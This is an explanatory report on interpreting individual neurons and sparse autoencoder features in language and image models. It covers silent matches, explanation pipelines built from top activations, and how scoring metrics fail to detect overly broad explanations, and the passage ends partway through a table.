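# Unexplained silence in neuron interpretation: knowing what makes a neuron fire but not what keeps it from firing

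## What a neuron explanation claims, and which inputs it leaves open

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and turns them into a single number. To explain a neuron, a researcher collects the inputs that make its number highest and describes in a few words what they have in common. This description is called a natural-language explanation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples, and surveys methods in which a second language model writes the explanation. An explanation such as "legal clauses" can fit every input the researcher collected and still be wrong about another legal clause, on which the neuron does not fire.

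### What it means for a neuron to fire

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer whose three neurons all receive the same three inputs: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The sum is 0.67 for a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and −3.02 for another with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, which in most networks also includes a constant called the bias that the toy layer lacks. An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the neuron's output, called its activation. The toy layer uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the two neurons output 0.67 and 0. A contribution that raises the pre-activation is excitation, and one that lowers it is inhibition.

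Feldhus and Kopf say a neuron in a language model fires when its activation is positive. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. To decide whether a neuron fired on a whole phrase, researchers usually take its highest activation in the phrase. In image networks, "neuron" often means a filter that produces a value at every position in the picture, and the threshold for firing can be much higher. Feucht and Bau describe one study that looked only at the regions where a filter's activation was in its top 1%. Researchers choose the threshold, and their choice affects which neurons count as firing. A neuron with an activation of 0.3 fires if the threshold is zero but is silent if the threshold is 0.5. Below, a neuron fires on an input when its activation exceeds the threshold and is silent otherwise. The threshold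 is zero unless another is given.

### All and only the inputs that fit

What would have to be true of a neuron for "years between 2000 and 2003" to be the right explanation of it? Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a strict answer. They treat the explanation E as picking out a set of texts, ⟦E⟧, and take it to mean that for every test input q

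a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧,

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q. The neuron fires on all the inputs that fit and on nothing else. The set has no end ("2001" belongs to it, and so does "the year before 2002"), so in practice a researcher tests a finite sample of it, together with inputs that do not belong, such as "pizza". Even this simple phrase needs a ruling before anyone can test it, since English leaves it open whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003.

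People want more from an explanation than a hint about the sort of thing that makes a neuron fire, which is all a looser reading would give them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, take the example of a unit inside a language model that seems to respond to harmful requests. If it fires on all harmful requests, studying it can reveal how the model handles any of them. If it fires on only some, the researcher has learned about those and may not know which they are.

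The strict claim has two halves, which can fail independently. The neuron may stay silent on an input that fits the explanation (a silent match) or fire on one that doesn't (an unexplained firing). Huang and colleagues call these Type I and Type II errors, and found both in explanations that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron explained as "color-related words" fired on violet and pink but not on magenta.

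For example, an invented neuron has the explanation "dates". The test includes 100 inputs with a date, and the neuron fires on 60 of them, which leaves 40 silent matches. It fires on 80 inputs in all, so there are 20 unexplained firings. Its sensitivity, the share of fitting inputs on which it fires, is 60/100, or 0.60. Its explained share, the share of its firings that fit the explanation, is 60/80, or 0.75. Adding more inputs without a date to the test doesn't change the sensitivity, but it may lower the explained share by turning up more unexplained firings.

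Most papers call these two quantities precision and recall, and unfortunately they do not agree on which is which. In general, precision is the share of predicted positives that are real, and recall is the share of real positives that the prediction caught. So everything depends on what is predicting what. For Huang and colleagues the explanation predicts the neuron: the fitting inputs are the predictions and the firings are the reality. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the words in the same way. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, start from the other end. They look for neurons that can serve as detectors of a known concept, such as French text, so the firings are the predictions and the presence of the concept is the reality. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, do likewise. The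 "dates" neuron therefore gets opposite marks:

| Usage | "Precision" of the "dates" neuron | "Recall" of the "dates" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts neuron (Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues) | 0.60 (sensitivity) | 0.75 (explained share) |
| Neuron detects concept (Gurnee and colleagues; Chanin and colleagues) | 0.75 (explained share) | 0.60 (sensitivity) |

From here on, this report uses the terms sensitivity and explained share in place of both usages. For example, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 across 300 of the GPT-4 explanations, which were from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scoring. In this report's terms, the average sensitivity was 0.64 and the average explained share was 0.50. That sensitivity means roughly a third of the inputs that should have made a neuron fire did not.

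### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts, and this is a well-known source of unexplained firings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Any short explanation of the second neuron will miss most of what it does. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) still calls polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models.

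The usual explanation for it is superposition. A network may have use for more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than a layer has neurons. It can still store them if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as few features are present at once. As a result, each neuron takes part in many features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call this a hypothesis in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and leave open whether it is true or merely useful.

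If it is right, researchers should look for the directions and explain those instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find these directions. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns those activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from the few that are not zero. Each number is the output of a unit called an SAE feature (many papers say "latent"). Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Like a neuron, a feature computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU or something close to it, so it can fire or be silent, and people also explain it with a phrase.

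Bricken and colleagues checked their features for both halves of the strict claim, which they called specificity (how often the concept is present when the feature is on, which is the explained share) and sensitivity. They put more work into specificity because they considered it more important for ruling out polysemanticity. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a feature can pass the specificity test and still fail to fire on many of the inputs that its name covers.

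### What a silent match might mean

Return to the 40 dates on which the "dates" neuron is silent. There are at least five things that could be going on.

The explanation "dates" may be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the explanation is "animal", the last three pictures are silent matches. If it is "pet", there are no silent matches, so the problem is the choice of word rather than anything odd about the neuron. Language models that write explanations are prone to this error. Tian and colleagues asked a model to write new texts that should make an SAE feature fire. In early trials, the texts were less likely to succeed when the model was given an automatic description of the feature along with the examples. After reading samples, they attributed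 this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise.

A neuron may also stay silent when its description is right. The evidence in the input may be too weak. For example, a sentence that alludes to a date without giving one may raise the neuron's pre-activation, but not to the threshold. Or the evidence may be ample, but another part of the input adds inhibition that outweighs the excitation from the date. When adding a concept to an input lowers a neuron's activation in this way, the neuron encodes the absence of that concept.

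Weak evidence and suppression can produce the same output. The remaining neuron in Feucht and Bau's toy layer has the weights −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05, and on the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 it outputs 1.57, nearly all of it due to the last input. If the last input drops to 0.05, the weighted sum falls to −0.10 and the neuron outputs 0 because its main source of excitation is weak. If the last input stays at 0.6 and the first rises from 0.2 to 2, the sum falls to −0.62 and the output is again 0, but this time the excitation is as strong as before and inhibition has cancelled it.

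A unit may also be silent because a different unit fires on that input instead. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires there, and it carries the first-letter information along with other information about the word. They write that the silent feature leads to "a false sense of understanding". Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that, in a random sample of text, a feature for Arabic script failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. In cases like these, the layer still represents the concept, but someone watching only the silent feature would think it didn't.

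Finally, the test input may be faulty. Language models write most test inputs and sometimes get them wrong. Huang and colleagues checked theirs by hand and judged over 95% valid. Most of the bad ones concerned spelling, which the model that wrote them had no direct access to because it processes tokens instead of letters; others came from explanations that could be read two ways. They removed the bad and ambiguous sentences before testing, so bad sentences are unlikely to account for much of the gap they found. Tian and colleagues had people rate 62 generated texts on which an SAE feature had stayed silent, mixed with real activating texts and decoys. The raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the silent texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts on which the feature fired. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. The sample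 is small and covers only features that were easy to interpret, but the result suggests that bad test inputs do not cause most silent matches of this kind.

### Why the positive examples cannot settle it

Each of these readings calls for different work. If the explanation is too broad, the researcher should narrow it. If the evidence is weak, they should try stronger instances of the same concept. If something is suppressing the neuron, they should look for the source, and if other units have taken over, they should examine those. If the input is faulty, they should repair the test. A researcher who picks the wrong reading can spend a long time refining a description that was fine.

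Tian and colleagues describe one form of this difficulty. When a feature is silent on an input chosen using its explanation, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the feature has a gap. They consider this problem worse for SAE features than for neurons, because an SAE feature is an approximation trained afterwards and can have faults of its own. A neuron is part of the network, so if its behavior doesn't match the explanation, the explanation is wrong. This seems right, but correcting the explanation also requires knowing why the neuron was silent.

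The examples on which the neuron fired do not help us choose between the readings. On each of the 60 dates that set off the "dates" neuron, the evidence was strong enough, inhibition did not cancel it, and no other unit had taken the case over. All the readings are consistent with those 60 examples, and more examples of the same kind would not change that. Sharkey and colleagues make a related complaint that explanations drawn from a unit's strongest examples rest on correlation and do not identify causes. They would treat every such explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. The 60 examples support a positive account, which describes the inputs that make the neuron fire, but they do not provide a negative account, which would explain why the neuron stays silent on inputs where the positive account predicts firing.

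A better description of what makes a neuron fire may still not explain what keeps it from firing. Suppose the 40 silent dates are all in file names. Changing the explanation to "dates outside file names" removes every silent match and raises the sensitivity from 0.60 to 1.00, but two explanations of the silence remain possible. The neuron may fire only when the month is written as a word, which these file names happened to lack. Or dates in file names may excite it as much as any others, and something about file names, such as a slash or an extension, cancels the excitation. Both explanations fit all 100 dates. A file name with "March" written out in it would distinguish them, because the neuron should fire if the first is true and stay silent if the second is.

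## How explanations are built from a neuron's strongest activations

The invented "dates" neuron had 60 firings to study. Real explanations usually rest on fewer, which researchers choose because they are the neuron's strongest. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) gave the procedure its present form. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Huang and colleagues later audited these explanations.

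### From a corpus to a phrase

Researchers start with a large collection of text, called a corpus. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which builds on OpenAI's code, uses 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. The researchers run every excerpt through the model and record each neuron's activation at every token, or about 3.8 million activations per neuron. For each neuron, they then rank the excerpts by the neuron's peak activation and keep the top five. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe using 50,000 excerpts and keeping the top 20. In both cases, the explanation is based on a tiny fraction of the corpus.

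The next step is to find what these excerpts have in common, which a person can do by reading them. Bills and colleagues instead gave them to GPT-4, the "explainer", as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The explainer outputs a short phrase as its explanation. To check the phrase, another copy of GPT-4, the "simulator", uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some new text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

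Neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain hardly any firings to explain. Starting from the strongest activations avoids this problem, and Atkinson and Feucht report that strongly activating examples led to better explanations than random ones.

Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, so they tried adding a revision round. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the team recorded the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the results. OpenAI reports, in a summary published under the same title, that this raised the scores. The added round could show GPT-4 text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, which the first round was unlikely to do. But the revised explanation is still a phrase about what makes the neuron fire. OpenAI also concedes that even high-scoring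 explanations describe "a correlation" and leave out the mechanism that produces the behavior, so they could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Later researchers kept this outline but changed its parts. Lee and colleagues found the list of tokens and activations hard to follow and about four times as long as the text. One format they tried instead gave the plain excerpt, followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens. This raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the explainer was the weaker GPT-3.5, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. The old format put a zero beside each token on which the neuron was silent. Leaving out the zeros did not measurably lower scores, so the explainers probably made little use of them.

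In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave their explainer 10 to 20 excerpts per neuron, had it write 25 candidate descriptions, and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations on other text. They did this for all 458,752 neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about five cents a neuron. They used only the excerpts with the strongest activations, although they sometimes found that the model's behavior depended on weaker activations that their descriptions might not cover.

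Other pipelines also include weaker activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline that samples documents from across the distribution of a feature's activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer received up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. The feature still fires in every one of these examples, because the quarters cover only nonzero activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still describes summarizing the top-activating examples as a prominent approach.

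### Why a broad phrase fits as well as a narrow one

*SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses an SAE feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of feature explanations, describes broadly as web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate the feature. The feature responded to a single programming language, Dart, and texts that mentioned Dart's libraries activated it strongly. Another feature was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

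It is easy to see how such a mistake arises. Count Dart as a part of web development, and suppose that every example the explainer receives belongs to ⟦Dart⟧. Since

⟦Dart⟧ ⊂ ⟦web development⟧,

every example belongs to ⟦web development⟧ as well. A hundred more firings on Dart code would leave both phrases standing. What separates them is a text about web development without Dart, such as a JavaScript tutorial. The procedure never collects one, because the feature is silent on it, and it sits at the bottom of the ranking with everything else on which the feature is silent.

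The ten Dart excerpts give the explainer some indirect evidence for the narrow phrase, since a fair sample of activations from a feature that fired on all web development would include JavaScript. But the strongest activations are not a fair sample. A feature with an activation of 9 on Dart and 4 on JavaScript would produce the same ten excerpts, and the broad phrase would be more accurate for it. Sampling from the whole range of nonzero activations helps because it would include the JavaScript excerpts too. If no JavaScript turns up, the explainer can infer that the feature is silent on it, provided the corpus contained enough JavaScript that some would have appeared in the sample if the feature fired on it.

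A suppressing cause is much harder to infer from top excerpts. Suppose the "dates" neuron fires on every date except those next to a slash. None of its top excerpts will have a slash next to the date. They probably don't mention penguins either, and nothing in them shows which absence matters. "Dates", "dates without a slash" and "dates without a penguin" all fit, so a sensible explainer will write the shortest, "dates".

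The same looseness lets one phrase describe many units. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even a perfectly identified feature with a single meaning can share its description with many others. If ten features are all labeled "web development instructions", a reader can't tell from the label which of them will stay silent on a given tutorial.

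Meng and colleagues tried to explain features without using examples. They object that a summary of examples describes what the examples share and may miss what the feature represents. Their explainer receives only the feature's decoder direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations when it fires. However, they trained this explainer on Neuronpedia's explanations, which other models had inferred from top-activating examples, and judged its answers by their agreement with more explanations of this kind. In one configuration of their largest model, agreement reached 80.5% on one set of 200 features and 56.1% on a broader sample of 1,000. They acknowledge that agreement does not establish that an explanation is correct. The decoder direction is also unlikely to show why a feature stays silent, because the encoder's weights determine whether it fires.

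### One BERT neuron, three concepts

Two years before the OpenAI work, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a clear pattern in the top examples may reflect the corpus as much as the neuron. BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs.

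In a second search, through passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for neuron 221 began with dates and reported historical events. In a third, through sentences from novels, the top sentences described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The model was the same in all three searches. A researcher who had searched only the Quora questions would have had a convincing explanation and no reason to doubt it.

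To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues made sets of ten sentences from a pool of 624,712 across four datasets. Each set held the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the ten that most strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of the 768 numbers), or ten picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how its sentences had been chosen.

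| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets judged | Both judges found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's activation | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Chance | 29 | 4 (14%) |

Across the four datasets, the judges found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. More worryingly, the top sentences for random directions look as meaningful as those for neurons, even though nobody supposes that an arbitrary mixture of BERT's numbers stands for a concept. So a clear pattern among a unit's strongest examples is weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

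They argue that the illusion arises partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one dataset to another. A simple linear classifier could tell the datasets apart from the numbers alone. They list errors by the judges as a third source. They also checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Some of these neurons may therefore track a concept everywhere, but many patterns exist only within one dataset.

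Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences with the highest activations in each dataset. They did not look for silent matches, and BERT's activations have no firing threshold. The extra datasets revealed what this report calls unexplained firings, which were sentences about football stadiums that an explanation about songs could not cover. The researchers recommend testing every explanation on several datasets. Most of the later pipelines in Feldhus and Kopf's overview still list only one.

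### Below the strongest activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence the top examples account for. They took ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and set one neuron's activation to zero on all 50,000 test images. For each image, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of its error). They added up the sizes of these changes to get the neuron's total effect, then calculated what share of it came from the images that activated the neuron most. The shares below are averaged over the network's neurons.

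| Images counted, starting from the strongest | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

Of two earlier methods for explaining neurons in image networks, MILAN uses the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. An image in the top 100 has roughly eight times the average effect, but there are so few of these images that an explanation built on them leaves more than 98% of the effect unexamined. The figures don't show that the weaker activations have a meaning anyone could put into words, and some of the effect may be noise, because Oikarinen and Weng count changes for better and for worse alike.

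Their remedy is to describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on an image x as

s(x) = w₁ · P(dog | x) + w₂ · P(pet | x) + …

Here P(dog | x) is the estimated probability that the image shows a dog. The estimates come from human labels or from SigLIP, a separate network that matches images with words. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the neuron's activations on all the training images, including those that activate it weakly. A search keeps at most ten concepts.

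Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block of layers responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Methods that use the top images identified the snow but missed the dogs. For ResNet-50, on images not used for fitting, the predictions of linear explanations with SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones, linear explanations scored only 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the neuron's average and 1 is perfect. The earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less.

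For a neuron with a ReLU, "the whole range" means outputs from zero up, so explaining it still leaves the neuron's silence unexplained. Weak evidence and suppression both gave the toy neuron in the previous section an output of 0, so a regression on outputs cannot tell them apart. The measurement of effects also misses silent inputs, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs 5 for a date alone, 0 for a slash alone and 0 for a date with a slash, because the slash cancels the date. With one input of each kind, the least-squares fit gives "date" a weight of 3.33 and "slash" a weight of −1.67, so it predicts 1.67 for a date with a slash, where the neuron is silent. The slash's weight is too small in magnitude because of the input with a slash alone. That slash may have pushed the pre-activation far below zero, but the ReLU turns any negative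 value into 0, and the regression is fitted to that 0. Slashes without dates are common in real text, and with ten such inputs instead of one, the weight shrinks to −0.24 and the slash nearly disappears from the explanation. Oikarinen and Weng's search also tries the concepts with the highest weights first, which favors concepts that raise the activation.

Some newer networks have neurons whose output can fall well below zero. In Llama-3.1, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a function that flattens negative values to nearly zero, and multiplies the results. Choi and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for the most positive and the most negative outputs. One neuron's output was lowest on text about the Pacific Northwest and highest on phrases such as "east coast". The negative examples are informative, but like the positive ones, they show what produces a strong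 output rather than what prevents one. Neither set includes inputs that make the flattened sum, and therefore the output, close to zero.

### Giving the explainer silent examples

An explainer could also receive inputs on which the neuron is silent, but how much they help depends greatly on which ones are chosen. For the Dart feature, a JavaScript tutorial helps to choose between "Dart" and "web development" because it fits only the second. A random silent text might be a football report, which fits neither and so cannot help. Similarly, if a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", the explanation "the word stop" fits all of its firings. It also correctly predicts silence on nearly any random silent text, because few of those contain the word. A near-miss such as "the bus stop" would show that the explanation is too broad, because it contains the word but does not make the neuron fire.

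In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) used similarity to select sentences that do not activate a feature but are close to ones that do. They report that these near-misses falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also report better explanations, but they credit the improvement to two other changes: splitting each explanation into components and refining it step by step along a branching tree. Their result supports using near-misses to test explanations, but it is less clear how much an explainer gains from reading them.

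OpenAI's results suggest that revision can improve explanations, since scores rose when GPT-4 was shown how the neuron had responded to its counterexamples. But GPT-4 wrote those counterexamples itself, and a language model may not think of the inputs on which its explanation fails. *SAEExplainer* used activations to train its explainer to prefer some descriptions over others. It presents the Dart and "Hates" features as successes, but two selected examples don't show how often such training helps.

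Several recent projects use counterexamples to check explanations after the explainer has finished. For each feature, the evaluation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* included up to 50 random texts on which the feature did not fire, and up to 50 harder ones on which it did not fire but a feature with a similar decoder direction did. The explainer had received neither kind. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for counterexamples to the claim that certain SAE features represent reasoning.

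Other systems let the explainer run its own tests before it settles on an answer. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer propose several explanations of an SAE feature, test them against the feature's activations and refine them. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an earlier system for image networks that can generate a picture or edit an existing one and then check how the neuron responds. Editing is especially useful for studying silence, because the system can change one thing in a picture that makes the neuron fire and see whether the neuron stops firing. Whether the system does this depends on the question it starts with, and the typical question, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is what the neuron activates for.

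Near-misses cause another problem when researchers find them through a similar feature, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* did. The similar feature fires on every one of these texts, and it may be firing in place of the feature being explained, as the feature for "short" did in place of the one for words beginning with S. An explainer that learns from such texts will write "words beginning with S, except 'short'", which predicts the silence correctly but does not mention the feature that fires instead.

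## How explanations are scored, and which errors the scores miss

Bills and colleagues scored each explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. About 1,700 explanations reached a correlation of at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of their neurons' strongest activity. In 2023, Huang and colleagues picked 300 of these explanations at random and tested them on new sentences.

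### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

For each neuron in the audit, Huang and colleagues looked for silent matches by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. They looked for unexplained firings by searching a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and having GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. These tests produced the sensitivity of 64% and the explained share of 50% mentioned in the first section. The F1 score, which combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, so the explanations had captured something about their own neurons.

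The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. Among these 300 neurons, explanations that GPT-4 had scored at 0.95 tended to do no better on F1 than those it had scored at 0.81. The weak correlation is not very surprising, because all 300 came from a narrow band at the top of the scale. The original score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones. But an explanation could clearly score above 0.8 even if its neuron stayed silent on many texts that matched it.

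One of these was the "Thursday" that the "days of the week" neuron missed. When Huang and colleagues looked more closely at a neuron with this explanation, they found that the days it missed had no "on" before them. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Both kinds of error seem to occur because the neuron needs "on" to fire, which the explanation doesn't mention. This rule may not be exact, since a neuron with the same explanation fired on "every Wednesday evening". The silence looks like missing excitation, although outputs alone cannot rule out inhibition.

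Explanations about a word's form, such as its spelling, had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other explanations. This may be because form is easier to describe exactly than meaning.

The audit offers only weak evidence that other neurons cover the inputs that one neuron misses. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of several neurons with similar explanations, and the F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of this performance did not depend on choosing neurons by their explanations.

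They also tested whether the explanations pointed to neurons that GPT-2 XL uses. For example, they ran the model on "The capital of Canada is" but gave some of its neurons the activations they had when the phrase named another country. If those neurons represent the country, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, although it took hundreds of them. An explanation can therefore get a high score even if its neuron has little influence on the task the explanation seems to describe.

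### Why ten excerpts can hide a silent match

For each neuron, the original score used five excerpts that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show why this test rarely detects text that matches the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a test contains the two years equally often, its sensitivity is 0.50.

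The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", and the explanation predicts them correctly. The mistake can only come to light if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus contains it, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

For p = 0.1%, the chance that the sample includes a "2001" is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score even though the neuron never fires on "2001". Adding random excerpts would help, but it would take about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one "2001". The audit avoided the problem by basing its test inputs on the explanation, so about half of them would contain "2001".

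### Two lists of numbers

The audit, OpenAI and other researchers used different scores. Oikarinen and colleagues put the methods of 19 studies into a single framework, in which every score compares two lists. The first, the activation vector a, holds the neuron's activation on each test input. The second, the concept vector c, holds the probability that each input fits the explanation. These probabilities can come from existing labels, human raters or a model. A researcher can also generate inputs from the explanation and count those as fitting.

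Many scores first turn both lists into zeros and ones. An input usually counts as fitting if its probability is at least 0.5, and the neuron counts as firing if its activation is in some top share, such as the top 5%. With such a threshold, some silent matches are inputs on which the neuron fired weakly.

Let N be the number of inputs, C the number that fit, F the number on which the neuron fires, and B the number that do both. Then

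sensitivity = B / C

explained share = B / F

F1 = 2B / (C + F)

IoU = B / (C + F − B)

accuracy = (N − C − F + 2B) / N.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either. F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank explanations in the same order. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the explanation and the neuron agree, including inputs that neither fit the explanation nor make the neuron fire.

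Other scores use the size of the activations. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (N σₐ σ_c),

where ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages. Two further scores use activations only to decide which inputs are firings, and then look at how the concept vector ranks them. The AUC is the probability that a random firing has a higher concept value than a random silent input, with ties counting as half. The AUPRC lowers the threshold for "fits" step by step and averages the sensitivity along the way, giving each step a weight equal to the explained share it adds.

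The pet neuron from the first section, which fires on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows how much depends on the choice. Oikarinen and colleagues score four explanations of it:

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Explained share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

"Animal" has a perfect explained share because every image on which the neuron fired shows an animal. Its three silent matches lower only the other two scores. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect sensitivity because they have no silent matches, even though they leave some firings unexplained. Of the three scores, only IoU ranks "pet" above the other explanations.

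Perhaps the most common way to check an explanation is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits them. This measures only the explained share. Raters who saw the two dogs and the cat would have no reason to reject "animal". The method is attractive because it is cheap. If a neuron fires on 80 inputs in a million, raters only have to judge those 80, whereas every other score here also needs labels for inputs on which the neuron is silent. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) reduces the cost of covering all inputs through importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and corrects for this in the calculation. It reports a cost about 30 times lower than with uniform sampling.

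### Removing labels and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests for any score. Both start from a neuron and a concept that describes it well. In the missing-labels test, they randomly remove half of the concept's labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add labels to random inputs, doubling the total, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

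The extra-labels test is the one that shows whether a score detects silent matches, which are inputs that fit the explanation but don't make the neuron fire. When the neuron and the concept match, every added label falls on an input where the neuron is silent, so each one creates a silent match. If the score does not fall, it can't be used to distinguish an explanation with no silent matches from one where the neuron is silent on half the inputs that fit.

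They ran both tests on neurons and other units in eight settings across vision and language models, and counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran the tests on simulated neurons that matched their concept exactly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every version. The table shows the percentage of real units for which the score fell, for 11 of the 18 scores.

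| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained share | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
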